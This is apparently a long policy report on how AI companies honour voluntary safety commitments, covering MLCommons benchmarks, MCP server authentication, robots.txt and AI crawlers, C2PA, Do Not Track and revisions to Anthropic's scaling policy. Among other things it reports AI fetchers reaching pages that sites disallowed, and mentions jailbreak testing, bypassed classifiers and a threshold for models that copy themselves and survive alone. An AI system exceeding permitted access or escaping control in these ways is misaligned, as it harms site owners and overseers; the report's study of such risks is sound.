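MLCommons grades a system mainly by comparing it with a reference. It takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of the two. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts, a system is "Very Good" at 1% or less, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% up to 6%, and "Poor" from 6%. "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%, but the other limits become stricter as small models improve, without anyone having to renegotiate them. However, the reference only reflects what two small models happen to achieve, and nobody has shown that this is safe enough.

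The score counts only unacceptable answers, so a model that refused everything would earn an "Excellent". MLCommons' rules forbid developers from tuning a model to refuse questions about the tested topics and from advertising a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. A breach can lead to a public correction or a permanent ban from the benchmark. MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to find breaches.

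MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 named systems, all from 2024. None was rated "Excellent". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b were among four rated "Very Good", and GPT-4o was among eight rated "Good". Mistral Large was rated "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output, so a buyer who looked up only the model's name could find the wrong grade.

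Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, but let companies that sponsored the work choose whether to be included. A sponsor that expected a bad grade could therefore stay out.

MLCommons withheld more in its later jailbreak benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reports on 39 systems without naming any. Under attack, 35 received a lower grade than on the ordinary safety test, and none did better than "Good". On the published scale, a system could earn "Good" while giving unacceptable answers to as many as 23% of prompts. MLCommons' policy is to hide names while a benchmark is in development, and it warned that the judges' error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Those error rates are a fair reason for caution, but customers can't use anonymous results to choose a model, and no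 developer loses business over a bad result.

By 2026 MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models and published safety results in English and French. It had planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of that year, but in the middle of the year it was still offering the version 0.5 draft. By contrast, Gray Swan had results for 78 named model releases in early December, including some from November. A company that writes its own tests can probably move faster because it doesn't need a consensus among the developers it grades, but it lacks the broad membership that might persuade them to accept its results.

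### When a benchmark is dropped

Researchers usually lose interest in a benchmark once it is saturated. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), models already averaged above 0.9 out of 1 on about a third of the safety tasks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also describes substantial ceiling effects in safety tests. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known role-play jailbreak on 22 models. Eleven refused every request, so the researchers added two other jailbreaks to tell the models apart.

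Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a statistical model from human exams in which easy questions give little information about an AI model. The information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the AI model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.05 for a 95% chance, so the easier question gives about a fifth as much information.

Ranking models is only part of a safety test's purpose. Even if every current model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a developer should still check that the next one refuses too. A researcher who wants a publishable comparison has little reason to keep running a test that every current model passes, so someone else, perhaps the developer or a regulator, has to.

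Shorter tests could make safety benchmarks cheaper to run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate its full HarmBench score fairly well, cutting the cost by at least 97%. But short tests are poor at finding rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand has about a 99% chance of answering ten randomly chosen requests safely.

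## Technical standards that work only if others honour them

Some technical standards have no effect until a second party acts on them, unlike a safety benchmark, which a developer can run alone. For example, a photographer can attach a signed record of origin to a picture, but readers learn nothing from it if a social network deletes the record. Whether the second party acts depends largely on what it stands to gain.

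### The Model Context Protocol

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared in November 2024, connecting an AI application to an outside tool usually took custom code for that pair. Five applications and a hundred tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or 105 in all. The application gets a list of what the tool can do from a program called an MCP server, which sits in front of the tool. The model picks one, the application sends the request in a fixed format, and the server returns the result.

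Anthropic's rivals adopted the protocol quickly. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, and Microsoft said in May that it would build MCP into Windows. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, so its rivals no longer depended on a standard that a competitor owned. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid projects across six online marketplaces, but classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

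This part of MCP is self-enforcing because a server that formats its messages wrongly can't connect to anything. But a server that lets in anyone who asks still works with every application. The first version of MCP didn't require remote servers to check who was calling. Since March 2025 the specification has prescribed OAuth for servers that do check, but checking is still optional. OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password.

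Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how many servers check who is calling them, and by what method. They found 28,715 candidates through search engines that index machines on the internet, and sent each one a message to open an MCP connection. Of the 7,973 that answered properly, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Only about half of the servers that checked callers used OAuth, the prescribed method.

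Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the 40.55% is not a rate of dangerous exposure. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave any caller access to more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each used it, 325 flaws in total. Nearly all had flaws in the feature that lets new applications register themselves automatically. The researchers could fully test only these 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, so the rate could differ among the rest.

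Securing a server takes up its developer's time. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes a team that found OAuth complicated to manage on a hosted server and ran its servers on users' own machines instead. That was sensible for the team, but a company selling an online service can't always do the same. Operators have a reason to protect their own data, but less reason to protect a customer's linked email or payment account, because the customer bears much of the loss if someone takes it over.

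### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Websites use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of their pages. A site can ask GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from all of them with two lines, `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`. The idea dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, formalised it in 2022. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file doesn't control access, and that a website can't use it to verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is.

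Search engines had reason to respect robots.txt because they depended on websites' goodwill and had little use for pages such as shopping carts. Websites got visitors in return. A company that collects text to train a model may send no visitors back, and it may most want the pages that publishers are keenest to protect. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to cover more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in major training datasets.

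Websites are more willing to block a crawler when they lose little by doing so. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt file AnswerIndex could retrieve, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, but only 6.7% blocked the crawler for ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI warns that sites that block the search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as navigational links. PPC Land (2026) also reports that researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

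Most of the recent figures on whether AI companies obey the file come from TollBit, which monitors bots for websites and sells tools for charging the bots. TollBit (2025) reported that the share of AI bots' requests that went to disallowed pages rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the last quarter of 2025, with ChatGPT having the highest rate at 42%.

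That rise could have happened without any change in how crawlers behave. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and requests 100 pages at random. About 3 of its requests will break the rules if websites disallow 3% of their pages, and about 30 will if they disallow 30%. Server logs also omit the requests that bots never made because they complied. To measure compliance directly, a researcher could change the file on some sites and see whether visits fall. TollBit also has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. Still, if AI bots generally complied with the file, the figure would have stayed near zero however many pages websites disallowed.

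TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 covers page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. About 15% of the fetchers identified on European sites reached disallowed pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, and two others each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in their robots.txt files. The 15% is a share of fetchers and the earlier 30% is a share of requests, so the lower figure doesn't show an improvement.

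In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using disguised crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which stopped after reading the disallow rule in the site's robots.txt file. In December 2025, however, OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages at a user's request, from its list of bots that follow robots.txt, PPC Land reported. OpenAI now says in its documentation that because users start these visits, the file's rules "may not apply". Google and Perplexity take a similar position on their own fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

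OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since a person's browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But a reader who opens a news article sees the advertisements and may subscribe. If they ask ChatGPT about it instead, they may read only the answer, and the publisher still pays to serve the page.

Some websites now block crawlers rather than rely on requests. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. The block works whether or not the crawler's owner agrees, provided Cloudflare can recognise the crawler. Publishers are also writing stricter robots.txt files. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) links this trend to bot traffic that now rivals traffic from human readers.

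The IETF has been trying to give websites a more precise vocabulary, so a site could, for example, allow search but refuse training. Its working group planned to finish around August 2025. By late that year, a final call for agreement had failed, and the group's chairs asked to move the target to August 2026. They thought agreement on a training preference was possible, but treated preferences about how AI systems use a page after training as a separate problem. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms and was making little progress between meetings, according to the IETF minutes.

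The August draft of Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026) still carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus. Keller and Thomson published another version in September. The August draft has only two categories left, training generative models and search. Neither covers a chatbot that fetches a page and summarises it for a user, which is the use OpenAI exempts from robots.txt. Under the draft, a company receiving a preference also "has a choice whether to follow" it. A shared vocabulary could still matter where the law gives such preferences force, because a company could no longer claim it misunderstood the request.

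### C2PA content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. In October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera to use it, Adobe builds it into its Creative Cloud software, and AI image generators attach C2PA records to their output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

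The camera or program writes a record, called a manifest, with details such as what made the file, when, and how it was later edited. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the signer. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the protected parts of the file since it was signed.

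A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is true, because someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard leaves some parts of a file unchecked, and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it can do.

The record is also easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some social media sites delete such data when a user uploads a picture, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes. Viewers therefore benefit only if the platform keeps the record and displays a label. The platform would pay for that work, but most of the benefit would go to viewers and people impersonated in fakes. Camera and software makers have a better reason to do their part because they can sell signing as a feature.

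In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. One video can't give a reliable rate for any platform, but seven failures out of eight suggest that having more cameras and AI tools sign their files would have done little for viewers at the time. A watermark, which the White House signatories promised in 2023 as one way to label AI output, survives more handling than content credentials because it is part of the picture itself, and it can contain a pointer to credentials that have been lost.

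Platforms could instead treat a missing record as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms would have to do this to deter people from stripping records, and that it would require signing real as well as synthetic content. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures are real and 100 are fakes whose makers have removed the records. If 5% of the real pictures keep a signed record, 955 pictures have none, and about 10% of those are fake. That is close to the share among all 1,000, so a missing record is almost no evidence of a fake. If 95% of the real pictures keep one, only 145 pictures have none, and 69% of those are fake.

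At that point honest photographers would want to sign their pictures to avoid suspicion, and C2PA could become self-enforcing. But the first photographers to sign benefit little, and not at all if platforms delete their records. The change would also cast suspicion on people with old cameras and on anyone who removes a record to protect their identity, such as someone filming police violence.

### Do Not Track

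Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users tell websites they preferred not to be tracked. When it was on, the browser added `DNT: 1` to its requests. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had a working group on tracking from 2011. By 2018 all the major browsers had implemented the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

Browser makers could add the setting at little expense. To honour the signal, websites and advertising companies would have had to give up data that helped them sell targeted advertising, and the standard set no penalty for ignoring it. Honouring the signal also became more expensive as more users switched it on. A site would lose little advertising income by complying if 2% of its visitors asked not to be tracked, but could lose a large part of it if 60% did.

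The final technical document, Fielding and Singer's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across contexts controlled by different parties, such as unrelated websites, and keeping, using or sharing that data elsewhere. It doesn't specify what a website must do when it receives the signal. The working group put that in a separate document, Doty, West and colleagues' *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which sets out practices that a website "may claim" to follow. A company could therefore stop showing targeted advertisements, keep collecting the data, and say that it honoured Do Not Track under its own definition.

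The working group also argued over who should switch the signal on. In 2012 Microsoft turned it on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10. Roy Fielding, one of the editors of the W3C specification, responded with a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, ignore the signal from that browser. Apache's developers disabled the patch a month later, and Microsoft reversed its default in 2015, as PPC Land recounts. According to *Privacy Preference Signals* (2021), the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, left the working group after Microsoft's announcement.

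In the specification, Fielding and Singer explain the objection to Microsoft's default. Websites will treat the signal as a user's preference only if they believe the user chose it. If a browser sends the signal for everyone, it becomes meaningless because websites can't tell which users care.

A default of "off" has the same weakness. Suppose 60 of 100 users dislike tracking, and 10 of them find the setting that asks websites not to track them. Websites receive 10 signals if the setting is off by default and nearly 100 if it is on, and neither number matches the 60 who dislike tracking. Companies can keep tracking most users when the default is off, so the advertising industry had a strong financial reason to prefer it.

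W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign of planned support. In a mailing-list exchange with Fielding about how to word the reason, a colleague blamed the closure on too few sites being willing to adopt the specification and browser makers no longer developing their implementations. Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari that March, arguing that an unusual value made a browser easier to identify, so the setting might have made users who turned it on easier to track.

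### Who gains from each step

Each of these standards has an easy step and a harder one. The table lists the harder step of each, along with MCP's message format, which companies adopted for their own benefit.

| Step | Who must act | Who gains most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using MCP's message format | AI developers and toolmakers | The same companies | Three major rivals announced support within seven months |
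| Checking who calls an MCP server | Server operators | Operators and their users | About 59% of servers found in 2026 |
| Obeying robots.txt | AI developers | Websites | Mixed; OpenAI, Google and Perplexity exempt some fetchers |
| Keeping and showing content credentials | Social platforms | Viewers and people whom fakes impersonate | One platform in eight labelled a test video |
| Honouring Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers | Users | Too few sites for W3C to continue |

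Companies mostly took the steps that benefited them and neglected the ones that mainly helped others. Adoption of security checks on MCP servers falls in between, and the benefits of those checks are split between the companies and others. Technical difficulty explains the pattern less well, since supporting MCP takes far more engineering work than obeying robots.txt, which requires little more than reading a short text file.

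Anthropic's policy on page fetchers is the clearest exception. If its fetcher, Claude-User, obeys robots.txt, Claude can't read some pages that ChatGPT can, and Anthropic gets no obvious benefit in return. The policy may restrict Claude less than it appears to, because TollBit found that only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, though 26% of North American sites do. Anthropic may also value its reputation with publishers, or want to avoid lawsuits and blocks by companies such as Cloudflare. People at Anthropic may also simply think websites should be able to refuse.

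The evidence for this exception is weaker than the evidence for the pattern, since it consists mainly of Anthropic's description of its own bots. TollBit's count of violations is also inconclusive because, as PPC Land points out, a bot that few sites have named in their files has few chances to break a rule. Such a policy can also be short-lived. ChatGPT's fetcher passed Cloudflare's test in August 2025, and OpenAI withdrew the commitment four months later by editing a web page.

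## Whether signatories do what they signed

The first deadlines under the Joint Commitment fall on 31 December 2026, so the evidence on compliance comes from the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Some signatories never did what they promised. Some produced a document or programme that fits the wording of the promise but leaves out most of what the promise was for. Others say they did the work but haven't let anyone check it.

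### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise on red-teaming, for example, becomes three: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the testing covers all the risks the text lists. The paper scores 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earns a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, show that it had met the indicator, so leaks and press reports don't count.

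Two researchers independently judged every case and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of interpretation. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies earned 52% of the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, with Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. The paper prints higher totals for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft elsewhere, but those don't match its averages. The table gives the share of points earned on each promise, with the last two columns calculated from the companies' individual scores.

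| Promise | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated pictures and sound | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share information on risks | 50% | 83% | 30% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
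| Protect model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

Forum membership itself earned companies some of the points for sharing information. But without the two indicators that membership could satisfy, members would still average 73% and other companies 41%.

Early signatories also did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. Apple, which scored 13%, signed in July 2024 and had only five months before the cut-off. Extra time can't explain much of the gap between the two 2023 groups, since even the later one had 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The signing date also adds little information beyond Forum membership, because six of the seven July 2023 signatories are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, which is below the September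 average.

### Cheap steps and costly ones

Companies don't seem to have mainly kept the promises that benefited them most. They scored only 17% on protecting model weights and 35% on helping with society's greatest challenges, but 92% on labelling AI-generated content, which benefits them less. The 92% is inflated because companies whose main models don't produce pictures or sound automatically received all four points, but the average among the other companies was still above 80%.

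Comparing steps within a single promise is more informative. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because membership in a NIST-run consortium was enough. Only seven belonged to a forum that appears to share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

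Results were similar for the promise to publish reports. Every company described what its models can do, which also advertises them, and all but Apple listed uses they consider inappropriate, which may help them avoid blame for misuse. The red-teaming indicators were harder to satisfy, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their testing covered every risk in the text. So the easiest steps scored higher than the demanding ones, even though the scores for whole promises don't follow profitability.

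### What the scores leave out

These scores measure published evidence, and a company's conduct may be better than its score. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, yet got zero for red-teaming because its documents didn't show that the internal exercises covered misuse and risks to society and national security, or how thorough the external ones were. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies never committed to publishing proof that they had complied.

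A low score for security is especially hard to interpret because a detailed public account of a company's defences could help a thief. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues accept that disclosure carries this risk, but point out that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how to evade it, and other companies could probably disclose as much.

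Some promises also didn't fit the companies that made them. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, so it may have few weights of its own to protect. The paper's summary gives Palantir zero for weight security, while the appendix gives it full marks by default. With the appendix's score, the average for weight security rises from 17% to about 23%, and ten companies score zero.

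The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without signing. The researchers' automated searches covered actions from the start of 2023, at least six months before any company signed. OpenAI got credit for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that it launched in April 2023. Salesforce earned its child-protection point for its role in a task force, and the supporting document dates from 2019. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their actions on each promise within about six months of signing,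 partly to show whether signing changed anything.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, either before or after that date. The UK and Republic of Korea governments were still adding signatories to their official page three days before the summit opened.

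The table combines companies' publication dates with the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| What the company published | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI (all by the deadline) | Magic, Nvidia |
| A draft by the deadline, a final version in August 2025 | xAI | |
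| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original sixteen met the deadline if any framework counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework a week before the summit. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

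The companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having broken the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

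Zhipu and Mistral are the clearest cases of signatories not doing what they promised, though each has a possible excuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI. That may explain why Zhipu saw little use for a framework, but it was already operating under Chinese rules when it signed. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral came last in the 2026 index and told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to AI. Mistral releases open-weight models, but the Seoul text makes no exception for them, and Meta and Nvidia published frameworks after releasing such models.

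A better excuse for the smaller companies is that the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company without such a model could argue that it had nothing to report, though that argument is awkward if the company accepted public credit for signing.

The publication dates are a rare hint that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so the pledge can't have caused those. Google published its first one four days before the Seoul summit, perhaps with the summit in mind. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month. Six companies are unlikely to have finished such documents within the same few weeks by coincidence. The pledge's deadline probably made them publish sooner, and some might not have published at all without it.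 Whether they also changed how they build models is much harder to tell. Newer versions of the frameworks are weaker evidence about voluntary promises, because laws in California and the EU now require some of these companies to have a framework.

### Promises kept on paper

A signatory can publish its framework on time and still omit the risk thresholds, or the conditions for holding back a model, that it agreed to at Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories have frameworks that contain all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

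Cohere's framework has none of the three. It covers dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, along with the measures Cohere takes against them, but it doesn't specify what result would make Cohere stop a release. These dangers are reasonable concerns for a company that sells mainly to businesses, and Cohere might reply that its models aren't at the frontier.

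Other frameworks have thresholds but weaken them with their wording. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that xAI missed its own deadline for finalizing its February draft framework. The final version describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so the company could ignore them all without contradicting the framework. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, because it records whether a framework includes an element, not how binding that element is. The Future of Life Institute later found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

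Larger developers also qualified their commitments, with exceptions that the Seoul text doesn't contain. In February 2025 Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google's condition is easier to defend, since one careful developer can't prevent a disaster that a careless rival causes.

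Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or check later whether it kept them. Yet under the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

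Companies could also comply with the White House commitments only on paper. They had promised to give outsiders an incentive to report flaws, but in July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks or getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said the wording was so vague that even these bounties arguably complied.

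Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for the same promise. OpenAI may have widened the bounty in between, or the two may have read its rules differently.

Testing can be a formality as well, because the commitments set no minimum for how long or how thoroughly a company must test. OpenAI fit its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

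### Testing that nobody can check

Companies sometimes test a model and keep the results to themselves. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of companies' red-teaming, or even exactly what they were testing for. Keeping results private doesn't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the commitments, companies should then give the details to trusted parties such as their home governments.

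Both sets of commitments include reporting publicly on what models can and can't do, which developers usually do in a system card, but neither sets a deadline for publishing the report after release. The lack of a deadline led to disputes over three models in 2025.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card, while presenting it as its most capable model. The company said it had tested the model for safety, that the release was experimental, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

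Google kept to its own timetable, since general availability came in June. But a developer can call any release experimental, and people had been using this one for weeks before they could read about its risks. A report meant to help customers decide whether to rely on a model needs to come out with the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a system card because the model wasn't at the frontier. The wording of both sets of commitments gave it a fair case, since they cover only the most capable models and OpenAI already had stronger ones. In May it added GPT-4.1's results on several safety tests to a public web page. The objection is that OpenAI alone decided whether the model was at the frontier.

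xAI's Grok 4 is the clearest case of testing that nobody could check. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised the company publicly. They worked for its competitors, but their complaint was easy to confirm. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card with results on 20 August. For the six weeks in between, customers had only his word for it, and they couldn't have told Grok 4 from a model that nobody had tested.

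## How companies revise their own safety rules

A developer that wrote its own safety framework can also rewrite it, which lets it drop a commitment without violating the framework. Revisions can be justified, because companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023 about dangers that no model posed yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all revised theirs since, and outsiders disagree about whether the companies were correcting mistakes or removing rules they found inconvenient.

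### How a framework works

In most frameworks, the company promises to put a certain safeguard in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, Anthropic is to maintain protections at least as strong as a set it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights.

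Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) bases its weapons threshold on how much more attackers with money and up to a year, but no special expertise, could achieve with the model than with what was online in 2023. Nobody can safely run that comparison in full, so staff have to infer the result from written tests and limited laboratory trials.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under the current version of the policy, the board and the trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

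### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised the policy three times by May 2025. The table lists the main changes and the reasons given in the policy's changelog.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | How close it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models fully at least every three months | At least every six months | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests | Below the thresholds, but its last round had run late |
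| October 2024 | Stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own | More testing and faster preparation | At the level it had chosen, the ability didn't call for stricter safeguards | Below the threshold |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Review all thresholds at each upgrade | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | Two months before its first upgrade |
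| May 2025 | Protect weights from all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Leave out all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk | The month of its first upgrade |

The longer testing interval looks like a correction for two problems that Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page: one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second problem is worse than the delay, because rushed tests that leave out these techniques can underestimate a model.

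The changes from 2025 are harder to judge. The March change allowed Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May while the next level was still mostly undefined. The May change took effect about a week before that activation. Anthropic's argument for it is plausible, since the main danger at this level is that many outsiders will bypass the classifiers, not that one engineer will steal the weights. But a company about to activate a standard also knows which parts are hardest to meet, and may relax them for that reason.

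### The promise to pause

In its original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. By May 2025 the requirement was explicit. If a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause training any model at least as capable. If stopgap measures didn't reduce the risk enough, it had to withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights.

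Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, explaining the change to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

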